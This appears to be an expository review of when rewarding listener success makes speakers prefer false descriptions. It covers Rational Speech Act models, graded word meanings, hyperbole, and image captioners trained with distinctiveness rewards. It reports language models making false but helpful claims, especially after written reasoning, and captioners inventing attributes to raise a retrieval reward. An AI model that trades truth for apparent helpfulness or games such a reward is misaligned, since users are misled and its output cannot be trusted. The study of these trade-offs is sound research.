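There is little direct evidence of how often speakers choose descriptions they believe to be false. Dale and Reiter mention Bradley Goodman's 1986 work on faulty descriptions, but Goodman mainly studied how a listener can recover when a description doesn't single anything out. Studies of colour words could include real cases like the orange mug called red. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) uses a collection of 948 human games, each with 50 rounds, in which a director describes one of three colour patches.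 The human matchers chose correctly in 97% of rounds when the three colours were far apart and in 83% when they were close. These scores measure how often the matcher found the patch, but not whether the colour word was true of it or whether the director thought so.

The human studies document rounding, redundancy, honest error and figures of speech. In each case the speaker either believes the description or expects the listener to see past its literal meaning. The studies therefore provide little evidence that people give up accuracy to help a listener when an accurate description is available, but they don't rule it out, since experimenters have mostly counted words and correct choices.

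### How vision-language models refer

Vision-language models now act as speakers too, and without special training their typical fault is vagueness. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, collected 1,485 images, each with one object marked by a box. People and models described the object. Other people then saw the image without the box and could click on the object they thought was being described, report that several objects fitted, or say they couldn't find it. The table gives results for people and for the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024.

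| Speaker | Listener found the object | Several objects fitted | Wrong object | No object found | Irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 59.8% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 51.7% | 31.5% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to follow Grice's maxims | 63.5% | 19.8% | 14.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 9.2% |

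GPT-4o could usually recognise the objects. With the ordinary prompt, its descriptions worked 83% of the time when the object was the only one of its kind in the image, but only 48% when there were several. It tended to describe the object at length without mentioning what set it apart, whereas people often just said where it was.

The most common failure here is a description that fits several objects, and it may be true of all of them. A listener-trained explainer might develop roughly the opposite failure, a false description that still leads the listener to the right object. Ma and colleagues classify descriptions by what the listener did, so they would count such a description as a success, and their figures can't show how often this happened.

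Models can also succeed in different ways from people. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) had pairs of models play the tangram game and compared them with artificial pairs, which kept the structure of the task but removed the partners' shared history. The models did well without developing names specific to their partner. They seem to rely on descriptions that the task and their training already made likely, such as "the one that looks like a bird". An outsider should find these names easier to understand than a human pair's private ones.

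Training for listener success removes much of the vagueness. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, a small open model, by rewarding it when a second copy of Molmo read its description and pointed to the right part of the image. They then tested the descriptions on people, counting a description as successful if at least two out of three people clicked on the target. Training raised the success rate from 75.2% to 86.0%, compared with 92.5% for descriptions written by people.

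The descriptions also grew from 15.4 words to 18.1, while people needed only 3.4. In a sample of 50 images, the number of unnecessary words per description rose from about 13 to 15. Wright and Suhr then added a small penalty for each word. In tests with a different model as the listener, the penalty cut the length from 19.7 words to 9.5, while success fell only from 61.9% to 61.1%. About half of the trained speaker's words therefore contributed almost nothing to the listener's success, and the reward did little to encourage accuracy in them.

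One of Wright and Suhr's examples shows how a false statement can survive in a description that still works. During training, the speaker sees a red box around its target, but the listener's copy of the image has no box. One speaker had been rewarded whenever the listener pointed to the target at any stage of the description. It wrote one sentence about a bowl of sauce, then added that a red box highlighted the bowl and made it stand out, which was true only of the speaker's image. The mention of the box can't have helped the listener find the bowl, but the description also said that the bowl was in the bottom left corner, which was enough.

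Wright and Suhr's main proposal is to reward individual words. They trained a model to predict where a person would look after hearing each word, and in one version gave each word credit for moving the predicted gaze closer to the target. The resulting descriptions averaged 4.0 words and succeeded 75.5% of the time, about as often as the untrained model's much longer ones. Another version, which rewarded the whole description if the predicted gaze reached the target at any point, succeeded 80.0% of the time with an average of 9.5 words. The shorter descriptions had fewer redundant words but were more often ambiguous. For the bowl of sauce, the speaker with word-by-word rewards wrote only "Bottom-left", with no mention of a box.

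## When does a model of rational speech prefer a false description?

Experiments with people rarely record whether a speaker believed a description, but a mathematical model of speakers lets us calculate when a false description would help a speaker more than a true one. The best-known such model is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds it from three imaginary people: a listener who takes every word literally, a speaker who predicts what that listener will do, and a second listener who infers what the speaker meant from what the speaker said.

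The literal listener starts with a probability $P(s)$ that each object $s$ is the target, and then hears a description $u$:

$$L_0(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\,f(u,s)$$

The fit $f(u,s)$ is 1 if the description is true of the object and 0 if it is false, so the listener rules out every object the description is false of. The symbol $\propto$ means dividing the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

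The speaker knows the target and scores each description by the logarithm of the literal listener's probability for it, minus a cost $C(u)$ that is higher for long or unusual phrases:

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

The number $\alpha$, the speaker's rationality, controls how consistently the speaker picks the highest-scoring description. With $\alpha=1$ and no costs, the speaker uses each description in proportion to how well it works. Finally, the pragmatic listener asks which target would have led the speaker to say this:

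$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\,S_1(u\mid s)$$

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the model with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use one word. If the target is the blue circle, "circle" makes the literal listener certain, while "blue" leaves a 50% chance of the blue square. With $\alpha=1$, the speaker therefore says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. If the target is the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give the literal listener a 50% chance of picking it, so the speaker uses them equally often. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares how often the speaker would say it for each object, 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, and gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The same reasoning leads from "some" to "not all".

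### Why the standard speaker never says anything false

If the speaker called the blue circle "green", the literal listener would give that circle a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, a penalty that no reduction in utterance cost can offset, so the speaker says "green" with probability 0. Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021) state in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* that the speaker will not choose an utterance in a state where it doesn't hold.

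Scontras and colleagues relate this to Grice's maxims by splitting the speaker's rule into factors. If all objects are equally likely at the start and $N(u)$ is the number of objects that $u$ is true of, the rule becomes

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto\left[f(u,s)\times\frac{1}{N(u)}\times e^{-C(u)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

The three factors correspond to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Raising $\alpha$ makes the speaker more sensitive to informativeness and cost, but it doesn't change the truth factor, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. The product is therefore zero for a false description at any positive $\alpha$.

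If a speaker would never use a message in some situation, a pragmatic listener who hears that message should give the situation zero probability, however probable it seemed beforehand. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses this to check whether a language model's interpretations as a listener are consistent with its own choices as a speaker.

The guarantee has two conditions. The speaker needs at least one true description to choose from, since otherwise every option scores minus infinity and the rule gives no answer. The score must also be logarithmic, and the importance of this becomes clear when the speaker is unsure of the facts. For such speakers, Scontras and colleagues use a more general score that rewards bringing the listener's beliefs close to the speaker's. Apart from the cost term and a constant, this score is the logarithm averaged over the speaker's beliefs.

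The speaker in the earlier example thinks there is a 40% chance that a friend lives in Nice. "In Nice" rules out every other town, so its average score is $0.4\log 1+0.6\log 0$, which is minus infinity. "Somewhere in the South of France" leaves ten equally likely towns and scores $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, so the RSA speaker chooses it. A reward for right guesses alone favours "in Nice" because it lacks the logarithm's unlimited penalty for ruling out something that might be true.

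Grusdt and colleagues use a less strict rule in their model. A speaker may assert something once its probability passes a threshold, and may call it likely if the probability is above 50%. At 40%, the speaker couldn't even say that the friend is likely to live in Nice.

### Word meanings that come in degrees

If meanings are only true or false, RSA cannot explain why people say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do. Both phrases single out the pin, so "blue" adds nothing. In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) solve this by letting the fit $f(u,s)$ take any value from 0 to 1. This value can be read as the probability that the phrase counts as true of the object, which allows for people drawing the line between big and small in different places.

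Their example has a small blue pin as the target, a big blue pin and a big red pin. A size word has a fit of 0.8 to pins of that size and 0.2 to the others. Colour words are more reliable, with fits of 0.99 and 0.01, and the fits multiply when a phrase contains both. After "small", the literal listener picks the target with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.2+0.2)$, or 67%. After "small blue", the probability rises to 80%, because the colour word nearly rules out the red pin. Degen and colleagues print 48% and 50% instead, which result from exponentiating the fits before dividing by their total. Under both calculations, the listener is more likely to pick the target after the longer phrase.

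To test the model, researchers paired up strangers online. Both partners saw the same three to five objects in different positions, and the speaker typed a message to help the listener click on the target. Fifty-eight pairs completed 72 rounds each, half of which were fillers. The analysis covered 2,076 descriptions, including some from seven pairs who dropped out. Speakers mentioned colour unnecessarily much more often than size, and they included more unnecessary detail when the other objects were more varied.

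The model, which has five adjustable parameters, reproduced the average for each type of scene almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, or 0.85 when Degen and colleagues separated the individual objects. The best-fitting values were 0.79 for size and 0.88 for colour, with cost parameters close to zero. This is good evidence that graded meanings explain redundant words, but not evidence about false ones, because the researchers sorted descriptions by whether they mentioned size, colour or both and did not analyse whether the words were true.

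With graded meanings, though, the model's speaker can choose a false word. "Big" now has a fit of 0.2 to the small pin, so its score is low but no longer minus infinity. In Degen and colleagues' simulation, a speaker with a rationality of 1 uses a false word for the small blue pin about 40% of the time. At a rationality of 30, close to the fitted value of 31.4, the speaker almost never does.

These falsehoods are errors by a speaker who chooses carelessly. A more rational speaker avoids them, because in this version of the model, replacing a false word with the true one never makes the description worse. A true size or colour word always has the highest available fit to the target, and a false one has the lowest.

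That protection no longer holds when the fit varies from object to object. Degen and colleagues need this variation to explain why people hardly ever say "yellow banana" but often say "blue banana". In their illustration, "banana" has a fit of 0.9 to a yellow banana, 0.35 to a brown one and 0.1 to a blue one. The modelled speaker mentions the colour 5% of the time for the yellow banana, 71% for the brown one and 96% for the blue one. All of these descriptions are true, but fit values that vary in this way can also make a less accurate description the best one.

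### Two birds

Suppose a listener has to choose between two equally likely birds. The target has a bright orange breast and the distractor has a dull, yellowish one. The fit of a phrase to a bird is the share of people who would accept the phrase as a description of that bird.

| Phrase | Fit to target | Fit to distractor | Ratio | Listener picks target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "orange-breasted" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% |
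| "red-breasted" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 95% |
| "scarlet-breasted" | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 95% |
| "bright-orange-breasted" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 98% |

Suppose a speaker can use only the first two phrases. Almost everyone would agree that the target is orange-breasted, and four people in five would deny that it is red-breasted. But many people would also call the distractor orange, while hardly anyone would call it red, so "red-breasted" is the better clue. With no utterance costs, the speaker says it 58% of the time at a rationality of 1, 77% at 4, and 95% at 10. Higher rationality therefore makes the false description more likely here, unlike in the pin example, where it prevented false descriptions.

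The reason is visible in the formula for the literal listener. If $f_t$ is the fit to the target and $f_d$ the fit to the distractor, then

$$L_0(\text{target}\mid u)=\frac{f_t}{f_t+f_d}=\frac{1}{1+f_d/f_t}.$$

The listener's accuracy depends only on the ratio between how well a description fits one bird and how well it fits the other. If "scarlet-breasted" fits each bird one hundredth as well as "red-breasted" does, practically nobody would accept it for either bird, but the listener would identify the intended bird exactly as often.

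The speaker can still prefer a true phrase if it is good enough. The true "bright-orange-breasted" scores higher than the false "red-breasted", but only by about 0.027 on the speaker's logarithmic scale. If the penalty for the extra word is larger than that, the speaker prefers "red-breasted" again. A length penalty can therefore lead a speaker to choose a shorter false description even when a true one is available.

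An accurate description can mislead a pragmatic listener, who takes into account how the speaker chooses phrases. The earlier speaker with two phrases and a rationality of 1 would call the target "red-breasted" 58% of the time and the distractor "red-breasted" 14% of the time. A listener who knows this and hears "red-breasted" picks the target with probability 0.81. If the listener hears "orange-breasted", the accurate phrase, that probability falls to 0.33, because a speaker who meant the target would probably have said "red-breasted".

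### Adding a term for truth

One remedy is to give the speaker a separate reason to choose phrases that fit the target. The score becomes

$$\log L_0(\text{target}\mid u)+w\log f(u,\text{target}),$$

where $w$ is the weight on truth. For "orange-breasted" the two logarithms are −0.351 and −0.051. For "red-breasted" they are −0.049 and −1.609. "Red" is therefore ahead by 0.303 on listener success and behind by 1.558 on truth, so "orange" overtakes it when $w$ passes $0.303/1.558$, or about 0.19. With a weight of 1, a speaker with a rationality of 1 says "orange" 78% of the time.

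For comparison, modellers have used a speaker who considers truth but not the listener. The literal speaker in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, a study of words such as "probably", chooses messages by how true they are and how easily they come to mind. If both phrases came to mind equally easily, this speaker would say "orange-breasted" 83% of the time.

The weight of 0.19 is specific to this pair of birds. Grosser falsehoods can be prevented with a smaller weight, and 0.05 is enough to put "orange" ahead of "scarlet". Harder line-ups need a larger one. If "orange-breasted" fitted 40 birds equally well, a listener who heard it would find the target one time in 40. If "red-breasted" still worked 95% of the time, truth would need a weight of about 2.3. An explainer whose weight was set on easy line-ups could therefore start making false claims when the distractors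 become more similar.

The truth term also needs a measure, independent of the listener's choice, of how well the description fits the target. People can judge this fit when the target is the colour of a bird, but not when it is a neural network's activation.

### Why neural listeners behave like the graded case

A neural network used as the listener typically scores how well the text matches each candidate. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponentiated score by their sum to get probabilities. Exponentiated scores are always above zero, so they serve as a graded measure of fit, and every candidate gets some probability.

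Suppose "orange-breasted" scores 5.0 for the target and 4.1 for the distractor. The difference of 0.9 gives the target a probability of 71%. If "red-breasted" scores −3 for the target and −6 for the distractor, both scores are poor, but the difference of 3 gives the target a probability of 95%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability. The margin in Luo and colleagues' captioning reward also depends only on the difference between scores.

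A listener that can answer "neither" behaves differently, because it compares the description's fit to the target with a fixed value as well as with its fit to the distractor. In the bird example, if "neither" has a constant fit of 0.1, the listener picks the target 66% of the time after "orange-breasted" and 65% after "red-breasted".

The neural listener's scores are also less like graded meanings than the comparison suggests, since they needn't measure truth at all. If the target is sitting among red berries, the listener may match "red-breasted" to that photograph because of the berries, and the speaker still earns the reward.

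### Exaggeration

In the bird example, the model prefers the false phrase by an accident of the fits, but a speaker who uses hyperbole chooses a false description for a purpose. Someone who says "It took a million years to get a table" wants the listener to understand that the wait was annoying. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Nonliteral understanding of number words* that basic RSA can't explain this, because it never favours a sentence whose literal meaning contradicts the intended one.

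Their model adds that the listener forms a belief about the speaker's feelings as well as the facts, and that the speaker may care about only one of these. Say a kettle cost $50 and its buyer feels overcharged. Suppose a literal listener puts the chance that the buyer found it expensive at 30% after hearing "$50" and at 95% after hearing "$10,000". If the buyer wants to convey the price, "$10,000" still scores minus infinity. But if the buyer only wants to convey the feeling, "$10,000" is about three times as good as "$50".

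Word meanings are strictly true or false in this model. The false sentence can score highest because the speaker's score doesn't count the false belief that the sentence gives the listener.

The pragmatic listener infers both the price and the speaker's goal. Hardly any kettle costs $10,000, so the listener concludes that the buyer probably paid less and is annoyed. Kao and colleagues measured this background knowledge by asking 30 people how likely various prices were for kettles, watches and laptops, and 30 people how likely a buyer would be to find each price too high.

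Kao and colleagues then had 120 people read statements such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" and judge what the item had really cost. People were more likely to suspect exaggeration when the stated price was implausible for the item. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.968, after the researchers had fitted two parameters to the data. In a second experiment, 160 people learned both the real price and what the buyer had said. They thought buyers who exaggerated were more annoyed than buyers who had paid the same price and reported it truthfully. The correlation was lower, at 0.775, but people's ratings were noisy. When the researchers removed the model's step of inferring the speaker's goal, it interpreted "1,000 dollars" entirely literally.

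Both experiments tested listeners. They support the claim that people can recognize an exaggeration when they know roughly what kettles cost, but they don't measure how often speakers exaggerate. *$(RSA)^2$* (2025) models the same judgments with a list of rhetorical strategies, and counts a stated price as hyperbole if it is more than $10 above the real one. Pairs of words and meanings that don't fit a strategy get a value of 0.001 instead of 0, so even the literal strategy doesn't completely rule out false statements.

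Language models don't interpret such sentences as people do. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested had suitable background knowledge but reasoned with it differently from people. Prompting the models to reason in steps based on RSA brought their interpretations closer to people's.

### Truthfulness and relevance as separate goals

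Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, propose that speakers care about both what listeners believe and what they do. An ordinary reference game can't separate these two concerns, because a listener who believes the right thing also picks the right object. So they designed a game in which true statements can be useless and false ones can be useful.

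The speaker is a guide, and the listener is a tourist who picks one mushroom from a patch of three. Each colour and pattern has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its colour and pattern values. For instance, green might be worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, with spots worth +1, solid 0 and stripes −1. Only the guide knows these values. The guide may make one claim, which gives one of the six features a whole-number value from −2 to +2, so there are 30 possible claims.

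In the model, a true claim earns the guide +1 for truthfulness and a false one −1. Relevance is the average real value of the mushroom that the tourist picks after believing the claim. The guide's overall score is

$$U=\lambda\,U_{\text{relevance}}+(1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{truth}},$$

so a guide with $\lambda=0$ cares only about truth, and one with $\lambda=1$ cares only about the tourist's choice.

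Consider a patch with a spotted red mushroom worth +1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. Suppose the tourist treats any feature the guide doesn't mention as worth 0, and picks each mushroom with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its apparent value.

| Claim | True? | Tourist picks the best mushroom | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spots are +2" | No | 79% | +0.47 |
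| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 47% | +0.28 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 58% | −0.06 |
| "Green is +2" | Yes | 33% | −0.67 |

"Green is +2" is useless because the patch has no green mushroom. The exaggeration about spots is the most useful of the four claims, 0.19 ahead of the best true one. But it scores 2 points lower on truthfulness, so its overall score is higher only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.91. Most guides would therefore choose the true claim, which is nearly as useful.

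In the first experiment, people acted as guides and chose freely among the 30 claims. In the second, they saw claims that were either true but unhelpful or false but helpful, and rated on a slider whether they would make the claim or stay silent. Sumers and colleagues found that people combined the goals of truthfulness and helpfulness, making graded trade-offs when the two conflicted. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, documentation for a library of formal models of language, lists the values of $\lambda$ that best fitted people's choices.

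| Instructions | Free choice | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favour relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The neutral values of $\lambda$ differ between the two tasks, so people don't seem to trade off truth against usefulness at a fixed rate. Training an explainer on listener success alone amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1, which is higher than the values for people, even when they were instructed to favour relevance.

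Unlike in standard RSA, the penalty for a false statement in this model is finite, so the speaker can choose a false statement if it is useful enough. The penalty is also the same for every false statement. "Spots are +2" is penalized as much as "Spots are −2", although the first is only an exaggeration and the second would send the tourist the wrong way.

Linglib treats relevance theory as predicting a $\lambda$ of 1 and concludes that the experiments falsify the theory. That seems too quick, because Wilson and Sperber require the conclusions that a listener is entitled to draw to be true, and a tourist who hears "Spots are +2" will draw a false conclusion about all the other spotted mushrooms in the forest. The experiments are better evidence against the narrower idea that speakers care only about the listener's next choice.

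### Language models as guides

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the role of the guide. They compared the models' direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. The models, which are now old, had not been trained on tourists' choices, so the results describe their existing behavior.

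| Model | $\lambda$, direct answer | $\lambda$, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Reasoning moved most of the weaker models towards helpfulness. They lied more, and far more of their lies were helpful. Liu and colleagues found this surprising, since a model that has worked out what the tourist needs could look for a true claim that provides it. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did this, and were always truthful and usually helpful, so the game didn't force the weaker models to lie. The weaker models seem to have considered the tourist's choice without finding the best honest way to influence it.

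Training on human ratings made Llama 2 and Mixtral more truthful and more helpful, probably because the raters were judging more than whether an answer led to a good choice.

Liu and colleagues then asked the models either to make a given claim or to stay silent, so they couldn't look for a better claim. With neutral instructions, GPT-4 Turbo refused to make false claims however helpful they were, whereas people became more willing to make them as the claims became more useful. When told to focus on helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo also made some of the false claims, and its behaviour began to resemble people's default behaviour. Smaller models didn't respond sensibly to such instructions, and Mixtral Instruct, for example, became less truthful when told to be honest.

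The GPT models favored honesty more strongly when the choices involved housing or restaurant meals instead of mushrooms. Without written reasoning, their answers favored honesty almost exclusively, but GPT-4 Turbo still made false claims when told to be helpful. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies a similar method to politeness, where a speaker may give up some accuracy to spare the listener's feelings. It infers how much weight a model's answers give to informing the listener and to being kind.

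## What happened when image captioners were rewarded for distinctive captions?

Formal models show that a reward for listener success can favour a false description. Image captioning is a good test of whether this happens in training, because researchers have used the reward there since 2016 and anyone can compare a caption with its photograph. Most of the studies made that comparison only indirectly, by measuring how often a listener found the right image and how closely the captions resembled human ones. Both measures can change while the truth of the captions stays the same.

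### Typical features of a bird species

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a system to justify bird identifications. It received a photograph and the species that a classifier had assigned to the bird, and it completed a sentence beginning "This is a western grebe because". The researchers wanted sentences that were both true of the photograph and specific to the species, so they trained the system to minimise

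$$L_R-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big],\qquad R_D(\tilde w)=p(C\mid\tilde w).$$

The relevance loss $L_R$ is low when the system assigns high probability to the words people used to describe the same photograph. The reward $R_D$ comes from a listener, a separate classifier that takes the system's sentence $\tilde w$ as input and outputs a probability for the correct species $C$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reward matters.

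This listener never sees the photograph. If most cardinals have red beaks, "red beak" earns a reward for any cardinal, even if a leaf hides the beak. Only the relevance loss discourages the claim, but weakly, because people wrote "red beak" about most of the other cardinals in the training data.

The data covered 200 species and 11,788 photographs. The listener named the right species from 22% of the human-written sentences and 59% of the trained system's sentences, so the system's sentences were much more typical of their species. This result could come either from a system that listed each species' standard features without using the photograph or from one that examined the photograph carefully and picked out the telling features.

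CIDEr, the usual measure of caption quality, doesn't establish whether the reward made captions more accurate. It scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human captions of the same image, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare elsewhere. Adding the reward raised CIDEr from 44.7 to 56.7, or from 42.0 to 51.9 in a version that wasn't given the species. But Hendricks and colleagues also built a model that was given only the species, and it scored 43.8, slightly more than the 42.0 of a model given only the photograph. The species-only model described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one that had none.

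The species name could strongly influence the full system's descriptions. In a further test, the researchers told it that a cliff swallow was a painted bunting, a much more colourful bird, and it described a red belly and a blue head.

### A critic that looks at the photograph

In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017), the same group gave the example of a pigeon guillemot whose black beak the 2016 system had described as orange. They concluded that being specific to a species and being true of an image can conflict. Their remedy was a five-step "phrase-critic" that checks whether the features in a sentence are visible. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe it fully in *Grounding Visual Explanations*.

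1. The 2016 system writes 100 candidate sentences about the photograph.
2. A program extracts the phrases that describe features, such as "red beak".
3. An existing model finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
4. The critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one relevance score, $S$.
5. The program discards sentences that the 2016 system considers too improbable, then picks the one with the highest $S$.

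The critic learns from pairs of sentences, one true of the photograph and one false, by minimising

$$\max(0,\;S_{\text{false}}-S_{\text{true}}+1).$$

The loss is zero only if the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one. At first the researchers took false sentences from other photographs, but many were so different from the true ones that the critic learned little from them, and others happened to be true. They got better results by altering one or two features of a true sentence, such as changing "red head" to "black head".

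To test the critic, the researchers asked three people to check the features mentioned for each of 2,000 photographs, and counted a feature as correct if at least two agreed it was there.

| How the sentence was chosen | Correct phrases | Sentences with no wrong phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Most fluent of the 100 | 76.6% | 52.1% |
| Best average match, without the critic | 76.3% | 49.9% |
| Critic | 78.0% | 62.0% |

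The 2016 system therefore got almost one feature in four wrong, and almost half its sentences contained a mistake. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for whole sentences, a rise from 51.5% to 59.7%.) The critic helped much more with whole sentences than with single phrases. Hendricks and colleagues suggest this is because they trained it to compare sentences, although a preference for sentences with fewer phrases would have a similar effect. The critic also made mistakes, such as accepting "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

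These figures show how often the system was wrong, but not whether the reward caused the errors. People didn't check sentences from a version trained without the reward, and some errors surely came from the species label or the limits of computer vision at the time.

### Distinctive captions that were also better captions

Luo and colleagues' captioner provides the best early evidence that the reward needn't make captions less accurate. Luo and colleagues combined the reward for distinctiveness with a reward for resembling human captions:

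$$R=\text{CIDEr}-\lambda L_{\text{CON}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CON}}$ is the penalty for captions that match another image too well. They included CIDEr because the penalty alone doesn't discourage garbled sentences. They then tested the captions on 1,000 pairs of similar images. Five people saw each pair and chose the image that fitted the caption. The table also gives SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions.

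| Captions | Listener model correct | At least 4 of 5 people correct | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 68.2% | 56.0% | 126.0 | 22.6 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 72.6% | 61.7% | 127.7 | 23.0 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 79.8% | 64.6% | 114.3 | 22.0 |
| Human-written | 74.3% | 82.4% | – | – |

With a weight of 1 on the reward, every score improved. SPICE's colour score is particularly informative because colours are easy to invent. On a separate set of images, it rose from 7.2 without the reward to 9.3 at a weight of 1 and 12.9 at a weight of 10. The captioner mentioned colours more often, and if most of them had been made up, this score should have fallen.

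When the distinctiveness reward had a weight of 10, the listener model scored the captions as more distinctive than human ones, but people found them far less distinctive. Some had become hard to read, such as one that began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". CIDEr also fell sharply, but that doesn't necessarily mean the captions were less true, because distinctive captions can score worse on CIDEr for using less common words.

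Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, made captions more distinctive without rewarding listener success. They found that the standard practice of training captioners to maximise CIDEr had narrowed their vocabulary so much that one model gave four different photographs the same caption. They retrained only its last layer on human captions, with extra emphasis on words the model was unlikely to use. In the version that produced the most distinctive captions, the number of different words rose from 753 to 1,964. A retrieval model using those captions to find the right image among 5,000 succeeded 33.5% of the time, up from 26.6%. CIDEr fell from 127.7 to 107.3, a larger drop than Luo and colleagues saw at their highest weight.

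### Longer training

Later work dropped the CIDEr term and relied on the listener alone. In the method known as self-retrieval, which *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) made standard, the listener is CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP compares the caption $c$ with the target image $i$ and a set of distractors $D$, and the captioner's reward is

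$$R=\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'\in D\cup\{i\}}e^{\text{sim}(c,i')}}.$$

This reward is the score of a Rational Speech Act speaker with no utterance costs and with a neural listener replacing the literal one. It has no term for truth. The captioner is first trained on human captions. CLIP stays fixed, which avoids the separate problems that arise when a captioner and its listener learn together.

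In *No Detail Left Behind*, Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024) repeated this training with the same small captioner, built on the 2019 language model GPT-2, and then continued for five times as long. They also counted hallucinated objects in the captions for 10,000 images, meaning objects that a caption mentions but the human annotations of the image don't.

| Training with the reward | CIDEr | Hallucinated objects |
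|---|---|---|
| None | 107.8 | 1,255 |
| 20 passes through the data | 108.2 | 1,033 |
| 100 passes | 92.4 | 1,102 |

In the first 20 passes, the share of captions that let CLIP find the image among 99 random ones rose from 76.5% to 83.7%, while hallucinated objects fell by 18%. Gaur and colleagues explain that the original captioner relied on stock phrases, which often mentioned objects common in such scenes but missing from the picture. The reward discouraged stock phrases because they fit too many images.

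With longer training, retrieval accuracy rose by 7.9 points and CIDEr fell by 15.4. Hallucinated objects had at first become less common as retrieval improved. They now increased by 69 in 10,000 captions, but there were still 12% fewer than before the reward. This increase is too small to show that longer training makes captioners much less truthful.

The count doesn't include false attributes, such as a wrong colour. Gaur and colleagues report that the captioner invented attributes to improve retrieval, and did so more with longer training, but they support this only with examples and the fall in CIDEr. Captions had also moved away from human ones in the 2023 paper, and its authors considered this desirable. Gaur and colleagues partly agree. In one of their examples, a more informative caption about a woman serving a man a hot dog scored lower than one about a couple of people in front of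 a food truck.

Another example shows how a false attribute can earn a reward. Training with the reward had changed how the captioner processed images but not the part that writes. A photograph showed a train and a red forklift, and the caption described the train as red. CLIP is poor at matching adjectives to objects, so it probably scored the caption about as highly as one that described the forklift as red.

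Deleting "red" would probably have lowered the reward, because the word helped CLIP find a photograph with something red in it. But moving "red" to the forklift would have made the caption true with little or no loss of reward.

Training the image-processing part seems to have made such errors more common. CIDEr was 97.2 when that part was trained and 104 when Gaur and colleagues trained only the writing part, even when they trained the second version long enough to match the first's retrieval accuracy.

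### What the distractors penalise

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog with a blue collar on a beach, and the caption says the collar is red. If the distractors are 99 random photographs, probably none of them shows a brown dog on a beach, so the listener still finds the right photograph and the captioner isn't penalized for the mistake. If the distractors all show brown dogs on beaches and one has a red collar, the listener will probably choose that dog.

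Random distractors are much easier to rule out than similar ones. In tests by Gaur and colleagues, CLIP used ordinary human captions to pick the right image from 100 random ones 81% of the time, but from just three similar ones only 51% of the time. Researchers had noticed the problem earlier. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) trained its captioner against the most confusable images in each batch, and *CapEnrich* (2022) collected a harder set of test images because CLIP had made the usual ones too easy.

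Similar distractors don't penalise every false detail, however. If none of the other dogs has a red collar, the false caption may not lead the listener to the wrong image. And because "a brown dog on a beach" no longer singles out the target, there is more incentive to guess at finer details. A false detail can even be the best available clue, as in the calculation with the two orange birds. Whether harder distractors make captions more truthful depends on what the distractors look like and which true details the captioner can detect and describe.

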